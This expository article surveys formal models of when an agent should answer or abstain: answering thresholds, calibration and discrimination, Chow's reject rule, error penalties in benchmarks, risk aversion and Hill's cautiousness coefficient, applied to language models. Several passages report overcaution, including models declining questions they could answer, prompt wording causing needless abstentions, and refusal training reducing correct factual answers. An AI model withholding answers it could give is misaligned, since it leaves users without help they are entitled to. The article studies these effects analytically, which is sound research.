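# Formal measures of reluctance to answer without enough confidence in AI systems

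## What it means to decline an answer for lack of confidence

Reluctance to answer without enough confidence is an agent's tendency to withhold an answer until it is sure enough that the answer is right. Some witnesses name a suspect on a hunch, while others say "I don't remember" unless the memory is vivid. Programs that answer questions also differ in this tendency, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can produce fluent text whether or not they have the facts. Statisticians, psychologists and decision theorists have expressed this tendency as a number or a function, and AI researchers now estimate some of the same quantities in language models. A model with too little reluctance gives its users confident errors, while one with too much declines questions it could have answered.

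Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked several models questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Suppose a model's best candidate is Sugeno, the right answer, and the model gives it about a 70% chance of being correct. It can state the name flatly. It can hedge, in words ("I think it was Sugeno, but I'm not certain") or with a figure. It can abstain and reply "I don't know". If it has a search tool, or a user who can clarify something, it can get more information before deciding. It can also give a coarser answer that is less likely to be wrong. *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, 2014), a review of research on human memory, gives the example of a witness who describes an assailant as "fairly tall" rather than risk giving a height in feet and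 inches.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways of getting a confidence figure such as 70%. One is to ask the model how sure it is, and the other is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible words of its answer. The two figures can differ, and the one based on word probabilities tends to be a better guide to whether an answer is right. Both are estimates of *p*, the probability that the answer the agent would give is correct.

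Much of the formal work leaves out the middle options and considers only answering or abstaining. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes a simple version for human memory. A person retrieves the best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is correct, and gives it only if that probability exceeds a preset criterion. In a language model, the corresponding criterion is the answering threshold, *t*. Faced with the Rosenblatt question at *p* = 0.7, a model answers if *t* = 0.6 but abstains if *t* = 0.8. How high *t* should be depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

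Researchers disagree about how to classify replies that fall between answering and declining, so their counts of abstentions are hard to compare. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) adds hedges to abstentions and calls the combined total "restraint". *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that carry out tasks such as booking travel by calling software tools. It counts a request for clarification as abstaining, but gives no credit to a model that expresses doubt and then acts anyway.

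### Abstention and refusal

A model may also decline to answer because the request is harmful, even when it knows the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, calls this "abstention" as well, and groups the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the question, the model's knowledge, or human values. That usage is too broad for studying reluctance, because a model's unwillingness to explain lock-picking is not evidence of how sure it must be before it names a prize winner. It helps to keep "abstention" for giving no answer because of uncertainty, and "refusal" for declining a request because of what it asks for.

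Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote matched questions that show the difference between declining out of uncertainty and declining because of a request's content. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes it answerable. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a book that does not exist, and changing the title to *Pride and Prejudice* makes it easy to answer. The first question leaves uncertainty about what the user means, and the second about the fact itself. Their third pair compares a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, where the problem is the content, with a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

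Declining for lack of knowledge and declining on safety grounds can look almost the same in a model's output. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found, in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, that the two also overlap inside the model but are not identical. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline on safety grounds, and an answerable twin for each. In six models, they measured how the internal activations shifted between each declined prompt and its twin. The shifts for knowledge and for safety pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement (1 would mean the same direction). A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals identified the knowledge cases with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the knowledge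 cases identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Itai and colleagues found a related effect when they changed a small model's activations directly. Adding the vector for one reason to decline made the model decline more often for other reasons too. These studies all used models that are small by current standards, so the size of the overlap in leading systems is unknown. Still, the overlap suggests that training aimed at refusals could change a model's willingness to answer plain factual questions. One training order that Son and colleagues tried, safety before knowledge, produced high rates of safety refusal and a substantial loss of correct factual answers.

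### Two meanings of "confidence"

AI researchers mostly use "confidence" to mean *p*. Kumaran and colleagues, for instance, define it as an internal estimate of the probability that a decision is correct. Decision theorists also use the word in another sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. An example from one of them, Brian Hill, illustrates it.

Hill's *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* describes two urns that contain only black and white balls. You have seen a million draws with replacement from one urn, half of them black, and no draws from the other. You might well give 1/2 as the probability that the next ball is black for both urns, yet you are far surer of that answer for the sampled urn. You said 1/2 for the unsampled urn because you had no reason to favor either color, and for all you know it could contain only white balls.

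An agent can be sure or unsure of two things: whether the ball will be black, and whether 1/2 is the right probability of its being black. Hill uses "confidence" only for the second, the agent's sureness of its own probability judgement. A guess of "black" from the sampled urn has a confidence of 50% in the AI sense, which is no better than chance, but the agent's confidence in that 50% is about as high as confidence gets in Hill's sense.

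On the standard Bayesian account, an agent has a single probability for each event and picks the option with the highest expected value, so its confidence in those probabilities doesn't affect what it should do. The probabilities for the two urns are equal, so you should not care which one you bet on. Many people do care and prefer the sampled urn, and Hill thinks they are being reasonable. In his medical example, a doctor puts the probability that each of two patients has a certain disease at 2/3, and the disease calls for an invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for the first patient, but the evidence for the second is contradictory and 2/3 is a best guess. A Bayesian would have to recommend the same treatment for both, yet a doctor who hesitates longer over the second patient does not seem irrational. Hill proposes tying the confidence an agent needs in its beliefs to what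 is at stake in the decision.

The same distinction applies to the model's 70% confidence. The model may have answered many questions about engineering prizes and been right on 70% of them. Or this may be its first such question, and the 70% may be a rough guess that could as easily have been 50% or 90%. An answering threshold of 60% treats the two cases alike because it considers only *p*. Anyone who thinks the model should be more reluctant to answer in the second case needs a theory that uses more than *p* and *t*.

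### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

A model's estimates of *p* can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. In Steyvers and Peters's example, a person or model that reports 75% confidence on a batch of questions is perfectly calibrated on that batch if 75% of the answers are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In data that Steyvers and Peters present, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.78 on multiple-choice questions and was also overconfident.

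A model can be well calibrated and still be poor at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) describes a hypothetical model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. A second hypothetical model reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is too high for its 80% accuracy, so it scores worse on calibration, but its estimates separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith point out that even a small gap is enough, since someone who assigns 0.41 to every correct answer and 0.40 to every wrong one has terrible calibration but perfect discrimination.

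Abstaining is worthwhile only if an agent has discrimination, the ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Without it, the agent will withhold both. Calibration matters because the agent's level of confidence is compared with a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, a model that assigns 90% confidence to an answer when it should assign 70% will answer when it should have abstained.

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and accuracy among answered questions is the share of those answers that are right. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also raises accuracy among answered questions if the model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The table gives invented data for three models on a test of 100 questions. Each model has a best guess for every question and sorts its guesses into a more confident group of 60 and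 a less confident group of 40.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surer 60 guesses: model's estimate of *p* | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Surer 60 guesses: number right | 42 | 57 | 36 |
| Less sure 40 guesses: model's estimate of *p* | 45% | 70% | 45% |
| Less sure 40 guesses: number right | 18 | 28 | 24 |
| Answering threshold *t* | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 70% | 95% | 60% |

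Models X and Y are perfectly calibrated in both groups. Model Z is not, and it has no discrimination because it is right 60% of the time in each group.

### Why the abstention rate does not measure reluctance

All three models abstain on 40 questions out of 100, but Y is more reluctant to answer than X and Z. On a question where each model puts its chances of being right at 70%, like the one about the Rosenblatt award, X and Z answer while Y abstains, because Y has a higher confidence threshold. Y's overall abstention rate is no higher than theirs because it can answer more of the questions correctly. If made to answer everything, it would get 85 right, against 60 for each of the others. Z has the same knowledge and threshold as X, but it judges its own guesses so poorly that its 40 abstentions do not make its remaining answers more accurate.

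A model's abstention rate depends on its knowledge, the accuracy of its confidence estimates, and the confidence threshold it must reach before answering. Only the threshold reflects reluctance. If the model learned more facts, its abstention rate would fall even though its threshold stayed the same.

Psychologists who study human memory developed a procedure for this problem, which Goldsmith and colleagues describe. Participants must first answer every question, then state how likely each answer is to be correct, and then decide which answers to submit for points. The share of forced answers that are correct measures knowledge. The calibration and discrimination of the stated probabilities measure judgement. The stated probability above which a participant submits answers is the threshold. The procedure also measures how closely decisions to submit follow the stated probabilities, a link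 that the simple model assumes. In people, the correlation is typically around 0.95 or higher.

One of Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments shows how much the benefit of withholding answers depends on people's ability to judge whether they are right. With ordinary general-knowledge questions, the option to withhold raised the accuracy of the answers participants submitted from 28% to 75%. With deceptive questions, chosen because people tend to be sure of a wrong answer, it raised accuracy only from 12% to 21%.

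Knowledge, self-judgement and abstention don't reliably go together in language models either. Cacioli measured how much information four small open models' word probabilities carried about whether their answers were right. On a set of trivia questions, the most accurate model, Gemma-2, had the least informative probabilities, and the least accurate, a base version of Llama 3, had the most informative, by a factor of about two. The relation vanished on a different question set, and four models are too few to show that greater knowledge goes with worse self-judgement, but they are enough to show that one is a poor guide to the other. Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models on questions at or beyond the limit of what a model could know, such as questions about events after its training data ends. They found no reliable relation between a model's calibration and how often it abstained or hedged,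 though they caution that 14 models leave a lot of uncertainty.

Models with opposite tendencies can get nearly the same score. The clearest example comes from a related decision, whether to call a software tool. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on this decision. Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. The models are about equally good at distinguishing examples that need the tool from those that don't, but Gemma needs more evidence before acting. In a separate test of 44 open models, Dong and colleagues found that size did not determine how much evidence a model needed. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one was reluctant to act and the other was too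 ready.

Even a careful separation of the components can go wrong if the wording of the prompt itself causes abstentions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) presents experiments in which merely adding an answer option led models to abstain on problems they could solve. The models' written reasoning and intermediate activations still contained the correct answers, and the switch to abstaining happened in the later layers. A raw count includes such abstentions even though they reflect neither ignorance nor a high threshold.

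## The answering threshold implied by the cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a blank, and takes away *L* points for a wrong answer. A test-taker whose best answer has probability *p* of being correct gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses *L* points with probability 1 − *p*. The expected score from answering is therefore

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

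A blank scores 0, so answering is better on average when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the answering threshold, *t*. Solving for the penalty gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so either number determines the other. With a penalty of 3, for example, three right answers offset one wrong one, and an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

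The table applies four penalties from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) to the model with 70% confidence in its answer about who won the Rosenblatt award.

| Error penalty *L* | Answering threshold *t* | Expected score from answering at *p* = 0.7 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Answer |
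| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without taking points away by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* points for a blank. If a blank earns 0.75, answering has the higher expected score when *p* is above 0.75. Kalai and colleagues point out that the two scoring systems are rescalings of each other. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns the scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3.

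### Chow's rule and the coverage-error curve

C. K. Chow derived this rule for pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters, in papers published in 1957 and 1970. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best rule for rejecting an input and relates the rejection rate to the error rate. In the cost version of Chow's rule, a correct classification costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. An answer has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer when *p* > 1 − *c*. The rejection cost *c* equals 1 − *t*, so a penalty of 3 corresponds to *c* = 0.25.

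Chow assumed that the system uses the true probabilities. If it does, its error rate can be calculated from how many inputs it rejects at each threshold, without checking any answers. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.71 makes the system reject ten more inputs. Its answer to each would have had a probability between 0.70 and 0.71 of being correct, so about three of the ten would have been wrong. Adding up the expected errors for each such step from the threshold to 1 gives the expected number of errors among the answers.

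The threshold also limits errors. If the system answers only when *p* is above 0.75, each answer has less than a 25% chance of being wrong, and the error rate among its answers is usually well below 25% because *p* is often well above the threshold. Real systems can only estimate *p*, however, and if those estimates are wrong, Chow's rule may no longer give the best trade-off.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the trade-off as a curve plotting the error rate among answered questions against coverage. An invented example shows how the penalty for a wrong answer determines a point on this curve. A perfectly calibrated model is given 100 questions. It assigns its best answer a 95% chance of being correct on 40 of them, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on the last 10.

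| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total score | Total score if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 23 | 23% | 77 | 77 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 90% | 16 | 18% | 58 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 70% | 8 | 11% | 38 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 40% | 2 | 5% | 20 | −130 |

The coverage and error rate in each of the four rows give one point on this model's curve. Raising the threshold moves the model along the curve. The curve itself improves when the model learns more facts or gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

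The system answers everything at one end of the curve and must never make an error at the other, where a threshold on *p* is no longer the best strategy. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that a learner that must avoid all errors should answer only where every hypothesis that fits its training examples gives the same answer. With a finite number of hypotheses, the share of questions it has to reject shrinks toward zero as the examples accumulate. But for linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the learner has to reject everything.

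Many organizations can't put a price on an error but can say how many errors they will tolerate. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three goals: minimizing total cost, maximizing coverage under a limit on the error rate, and minimizing the error rate at a required level of coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which answers when the expected loss is below a cutoff, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it is exactly at the cutoff. In the example above, suppose the limit on the error rate is 10%. Answering only the 40 surest questions gives an error rate of 5%, and adding all 30 of the next group raises it to 11%. The model does best by answering the 40 and a random two thirds of the 30, which gives 6 errors in 60 answers.

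A cost and an error limit are not interchangeable for measuring reluctance, though, because the threshold under an error limit depends on the mix of questions. A penalty of 3 puts the threshold at 0.75 whatever the questions are. Under a 10% error limit, if the 40 easiest questions were removed from the example, the model could no longer answer any of the 80% group, even though its operator's tolerance for errors had not changed.

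### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score 0, so *L* = 0 and the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever the test-taker believes. If the list of possible answers is finite and at least one is correct, then some answer must have a probability above zero, and giving it has a higher expected score than the 0 for abstaining.

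Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how a penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini is more accurate, but if a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1, the scores per hundred questions would be −4.8 for GPT-5-mini and −56.2 for o4-mini.

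Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten evaluations used by four popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its grading scale assigns 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

The proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker that maximizes its score. It explains the behavior of actual models only to the extent that these scores shape them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores have a large influence because developers consider them when choosing data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but the review of leaderboards does not measure that influence. As a remedy, they propose stating the penalty in the prompt so that the model can apply the right threshold.

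Adding a penalty does not always make abstention worthwhile. Multiple-choice exams often set the penalty so that a random guess scores zero on average. With five options, that means *L* = 1/4 and the threshold is 0.2. But the five options' probabilities add up to 1, so the most likely option always has at least a 20% chance of being right. *To Guess or Not to Guess*, a paper on exam scoring, shows that a test-taker who wants to maximize their expected score under these rules never does worse by answering. The instructions for such exams usually discourage guessing, and students who follow them can lose points. Leaving a question blank is worthwhile only if the penalty raises the threshold above the best guess's probability of being right.

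### Risk aversion

The threshold *L*/(1 + *L*) is right for an agent that cares only about its average score. Economists call such an agent risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent would rather have a sure result than a gamble with the same average, and they represent its preferences with a utility function *u*, which rises with the score but flattens out. Answering now has an expected utility of *p* × *u*(1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(−*L*), and abstaining has a utility of *u*(0). Answering is better when

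*p* > (*u*(0) − *u*(−*L*)) / (*u*(1) − *u*(−*L*)).

If *u*(*x*) = *x*, this is the old threshold again.

The utility function *u*(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/2) is a standard form of risk aversion in which the points an agent already has don't affect its next choice. With a penalty of 3, *u*(1) is −0.607, *u*(0) is −1 and *u*(−3) is −4.482. The threshold is 3.482/3.875, or about 0.90, compared with 0.75 for a risk-neutral agent. With a penalty of 1, risk aversion raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.62. With no penalty, as in plain accuracy scoring, the threshold stays at zero however risk-averse the agent is, because a blank and a wrong answer score the same.

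Risk aversion also breaks the equivalence between penalizing errors and rewarding blanks. If a blank earns 0.75 and an error scores zero, the same agent has a threshold of about 0.79 rather than 0.90, because the gap between a right and a wrong answer is now 1 point instead of 4. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* proves that the two systems are equivalent only for risk-neutral test-takers. In its field experiment with real exams, students responded differently to the two systems, as risk aversion predicts. The number of questions they left blank depended on their knowledge, their gender and the scoring system. An article on VoxEU explains that if women are more risk-averse on average, penalties for wrong answers will lead them to skip more questions and will lower their expected scores.

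A threshold of 0.90 can therefore have several explanations. The agent may be risk-neutral and face a penalty of 9. It may instead face a penalty of 3 and be either risk-averse, with the utility function above, or loss-averse, counting each lost point as heavily as three gained ones. Distinguishing these cases requires observing behavior at several penalties, and even that doesn't always work. If the penalty drops from 3 to 1, the risk-averse agent's threshold falls to 0.62, while the loss-averse agent's falls only to 0.75.

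### How many examples a learner needs

Chow's rule assumes that *p* is known. A learner that starts with no knowledge must learn from examples both what to answer and when to abstain. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows how the number of examples it needs depends on the threshold.

In Jiang's setting, every question has a yes-or-no answer. The learner is given a set of possible answer keys, one of which is true, and the correct answers to *n* questions drawn at random. It then answers a new question from the same source or abstains. Jiang measures how far the learner's expected score falls short of a perfect 1. An abstention falls short by 1 point and an error by *K* = 1 + *L* points, which equals 1/(1 − *t*). Let *M* be the smallest expected shortfall that a learner can guarantee, whatever the true key and the mix of questions.

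For thresholds up to 1/2, the option to abstain does not reduce *M* at all. A coin flip on a yes-or-no question is right half the time and costs *K*/2 on average, which is at most 1, the price of abstaining. For thresholds of 1/2 and above, Jiang's main theorem is

π / (4e(*n* + 1)) ≤ *M* ≤ 4π / (*n* + 1),

where e is about 2.718 and π is not the circle constant but a measure of how complicated the set of possible keys is. In words, the best achievable shortfall is π divided by the number of examples, give or take a constant factor. (The result leaves out trivial sets of keys, for which one example settles everything.)

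The value of π comes from structures that Jiang calls panel systems. A panel system starts with any pattern of yes and no answers. It has a collection of sets of *k* − 1 questions and a collection of sets of *k* questions, chosen so that flipping the answers in any one of these sets produces a pattern that the possible keys allow. If each smaller set lies inside at least *a* of the larger ones, and each larger set contains at least *b* of the smaller ones, the system has the value min{*a*, *Lb*}. The largest such value on at most *n* + 1 questions is π.

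Two better-known quantities limit π. It is at least half of min{*d*, *n* + 1}, where *d* is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of questions on which every combination of answers is possible. It is at most min{*s*, *n* + 1}, where *s* is the star number, the size of the largest set of questions on which some possible combination of answers stays possible after flipping any single answer. The VC dimension governs learning when abstention does not help, and the star number does so when errors are forbidden. Between these two cases, π can depend on the penalty and the number of examples. If the VC dimension is finite, π stops growing once *n* is large enough, and after that doubling the number of examples halves both bounds.

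How much a learner gains from being able to abstain depends on what it is learning. If the questions are about unrelated facts, the answer to one doesn't help predict the others, and the learner has an even chance of guessing a fact missing from the examples. The average penalty is *K*/2 for guessing and 1 for abstaining. The option to abstain then divides the worst-case shortfall by exactly 1, 2 and 5 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and no set of keys allows a larger gain. The gain is much smaller when nearly all the answers are "no" and only a few unknown exceptions are "yes". In that case, with enough questions and examples, the gain is less than a factor of 2 however high the penalty for a wrong answer, because "no" is already a good answer to a new question.

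The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 43, so the theorem is better for comparing thresholds than for planning how much data to collect. It also assumes error-free examples and only two possible answers. The lack of any gain below *t* = 1/2 does not apply to open questions like the one about the Rosenblatt award, where a blind guess is almost sure to be wrong and abstaining can help at much lower thresholds.

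### Where the rule stops

The threshold stays at 0.75 (3,000/4,000) if all the payoffs are multiplied by a thousand, so that a right answer earns 1,000 points and a wrong one loses 3,000. A risk-neutral agent therefore needs the same probability of being correct to give a film's release date as to give a drug dose, if the ratio of loss to gain is the same. The size of the stakes does matter to a risk-averse agent. For the agent with the exponential utility function, multiplying the payoffs by ten raises the threshold from 0.90 to above 0.99999.

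Neither kind of agent considers how well founded *p* is. If the 70% for the Rosenblatt award is only a rough guess, with 50% and 90% equally likely, answering at a penalty of 1 has an expected score of 0 if *p* is 50% and 0.8 if it is 90%. The average is 0.4, the same as the expected score when the 70% rests on a long record of similar questions. The same holds with any utility function, since expected utility is also an average over the possible values of *p*. A higher penalty or more risk aversion can make an agent abstain in both situations, but neither can make it answer only when the 70% is well founded.

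## The cautiousness coefficient, which asks for more confidence when more is at stake

To treat a well-founded 70% differently from a rough guess, an agent needs a way to represent how sure it is of its probabilities, and a rule for when that matters. Brian Hill has proposed both. His *Confidence and decision* (2013) describes a hypothetical regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The governor's experts disagree somewhat, but he takes "at most 1 in 100,000" as a fair summary of the probability that the fumes reach the fields, and he approves the factory. The project falls through, and he then considers a plan to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The pollen is as likely to reach other farms as the fumes were to reach the fields, because both depend on the same weather, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand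 times larger. An expected-value calculation with the old estimate would favor approval again, but the governor hesitates because he isn't sure enough of the estimate to rely on it when so much is at stake.

Hill thinks the governor's hesitation is reasonable and turns it into a maxim: the more important a decision is, the more confidence you need in a belief before using it to decide. The governor can follow this maxim without changing his best estimate or how bad he thinks the harm would be.

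### Confidence rankings

Hill represents an agent's confidence in its beliefs with a confidence ranking, a family of nested sets of probability measures. A probability measure gives every event a probability. Each set corresponds to a level of confidence, and higher levels have larger sets. The agent holds a judgment at a given level if the judgment is true under every measure in that level's set. Larger sets contain more measures under which a judgment might be false, so the agent holds fewer judgments at higher levels.

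Suppose an engineer has data on how often a reactor component fails. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of failure runs from 0.0002 to 0.0005, and the 99% interval from 0.00005 to 0.00065. If the engineer relies only on these data, the claim that the probability is below 0.00065 holds at both levels, but the claim that it is above 0.0002 holds only at the 95% level. The engineer is therefore more confident in the first claim.

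Only the order of the sets matters, so the engineer doesn't have to say how much more confident she is in one judgment than in another. Earlier models used numbers for this. Hill credits the first to Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who in 1982 gave each probability measure a score for "epistemic reliability". In 1992 Nau attached a confidence number to each statement about probabilities. Gärdenfors and Sahlin did not model how the stakes determine the confidence an agent needs, and Nau's model does not separate that from the confidence the agent has.

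Hill represents the confidence requirement as a separate function, the cautiousness coefficient *D*, which takes the stakes of a decision and returns a set from the confidence ranking. As the stakes rise, the set either stays the same or grows, so if *r* ≤ *s*, then *D*(*r*) ⊆ *D*(*s*).

AI researchers had tried varying the required confidence with the stakes long before. *Evidential Reasoning in a Network Usage Prediction Testbed* (2013), an early AI paper that went online decades later, credits the idea to work by Loui in 1985. Its program bet on network usage, using probability intervals at either the 70% or the 90% confidence level. It used the lower level for larger lotteries, the reverse of Hill's maxim. This gave a ratio of gains to losses of 5.3, compared with 4.0 and 4.8 for the fixed levels. The test had only 40 queries, so the result is weak evidence either way.

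### Two decision rules

Once *D* has picked out a set, the agent needs a way to choose with it. The rule that Hill studies in 2013 values each option *f* at its lowest expected utility over the set:

*V*(*f*) = min E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)], taken over all *p* in *D*(σ(*f*)).

Here σ(*f*) is the stakes of option *f*, which Hill measures by how bad its worst possible outcome is. The agent picks the option with the highest value. If *D* returned the same set whatever the stakes, this would be maxmin expected utility, an older rule.

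To apply the rule to a question, suppose that a right answer earns *s* points, a wrong one loses 3*s*, and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is (4*p* − 3)*s*. The table shows an agent whose best estimate of *p* is 0.8. The agent's ranking has three sets to keep the arithmetic short, whereas Hill's theorems use a continuous range.

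| Stakes | Values of *p* in the set | Value of answering at best estimate | Value of answering in worst case | Lowest-expected-utility rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 only | 0.2*s* | 0.2*s* | Answer |
| Middle | 0.7 to 0.88 | 0.2*s* | −0.2*s* | Abstain |
| High | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.2*s* | −1*s* | Abstain |

The worst case is the lowest probability in the set. When the only choices are to answer or abstain, the rule therefore compares that probability with the ordinary answering threshold, *t* = 0.75. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change *t*, but it can enlarge the set and so turn an answer into an abstention. An agent with much better evidence for its estimate of 0.8 might use a range of only 0.78 to 0.82 at high stakes, and would still answer.

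*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) uses a different rule, unanimity. The agent prefers *f* to *g* only if *f* has at least as high an expected utility as *g* under every measure in *D*((*f*, *g*)), where the stakes are now those of the choice between the two options. Truman Bewley proposed this rule for a fixed set of measures. Under unanimity, the agent prefers answering if its whole range lies above 0.75, and abstaining if the whole range lies below 0.75. At middle and high stakes, the range extends to both sides of 0.75, so the agent has no preference.

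An undecided agent may stay with the status quo, postpone the decision or hand it to someone else. If it has to choose, Hill describes two strategies. It can respect confidence, which means using only the beliefs that *D* allows and applying a more cautious rule to them, such as judging each option by its lowest expected utility. A government does this when it bases climate policy only on full scientific certainties. Or the agent can go on hunches and use all its beliefs, however weakly it holds them, like an entrepreneur who follows a gut feeling. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same *D* can therefore behave in opposite ways when they are forced to choose. At middle stakes in the example, an agent that respects confidence abstains, while one that goes on its hunch of 0.8 answers.

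### Comparing two agents

If one agent abstains more than another, it may be less sure of its beliefs, or it may need to be surer before it acts. Hill separates these explanations by comparing agents that are "confidence equivalent". Such agents have the same preferences among sure outcomes. For each level of stakes, the preferences one agent has between uncertain options and sure outcomes also match those the other has at some level, possibly a different one. Hill proves that two agents are confidence equivalent exactly when they have the same confidence ranking and the same utility function, up to the choice of scale and zero point.

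He then defines what it means for one of them to be more averse to choosing in the absence of confidence. Let *f* be any uncertain option and *c*, *d* and *e* any sure outcomes, and write ≽₁ and ≽₂ for "is at least as good as" according to agents 1 and 2. The mixture α*f* + (1 − α)*d* gives *f* with probability α and *d* otherwise. Mixing in a sure outcome is a way of raising or lowering the stakes, because it changes the worst outcome. Agent 1 is more averse than agent 2 if, for all *f*, *c*, *d*, *e* and every α above 0 and up to 1:

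- if α*f* + (1 − α)*d* ≽₁ α*c* + (1 − α)*d* whenever the worst outcome of α*f* + (1 − α)*d* is ≽₁ *e*,
- then α*f* + (1 − α)*d* ≽₂ α*c* + (1 − α)*d* whenever the worst outcome of α*f* + (1 − α)*d* is ≽₂ *e*.

In words, if agent 1 prefers an uncertain option to a sure one at some level of stakes and at all lower levels, then so does agent 2. Hill proves that this is equivalent to a condition on the two cautiousness coefficients:

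*D*₁(*r*) ⊇ *D*₂(*r*) for every level of stakes *r*.

It is also equivalent to agent 1 being more ambiguity averse than agent 2, meaning that whenever agent 1 likes an uncertain option at least as much as a sure one, agent 2 does too.

Suppose the agent in the table is A, and agent B has the same confidence ranking but relies on its best estimate of 0.8 at low and middle stakes. B uses the range from 0.7 to 0.88 at high stakes, and the widest range only at still higher stakes. B answers at low and middle stakes, while A answers only at low stakes. At every level of stakes, A's set contains B's, so A is more averse to choosing in the absence of confidence. The well-informed agent with the range from 0.78 to 0.82 also answers more often than A, but Hill's definition does not compare the two because their confidence rankings differ.

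Two agents with the same ranking may still not be comparable. If A requires more confidence than B at low stakes but less at high stakes, neither is more averse overall. Because *D* is a function, reducing it to one number would lose this information.

### Paying to defer

An agent that isn't sure enough can often pass the decision on, but usually at a price, such as a fee or a delay. Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, gives a rule for choosing from a set of options *A* when deferral costs *x*:

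1. If some option is best under every measure in *D*(*A*), choose it.
2. If there is no such option, and deciding without enough confidence is no more costly than paying *x*, choose the option with the highest expected utility on your best single estimate.
3. Otherwise, defer.

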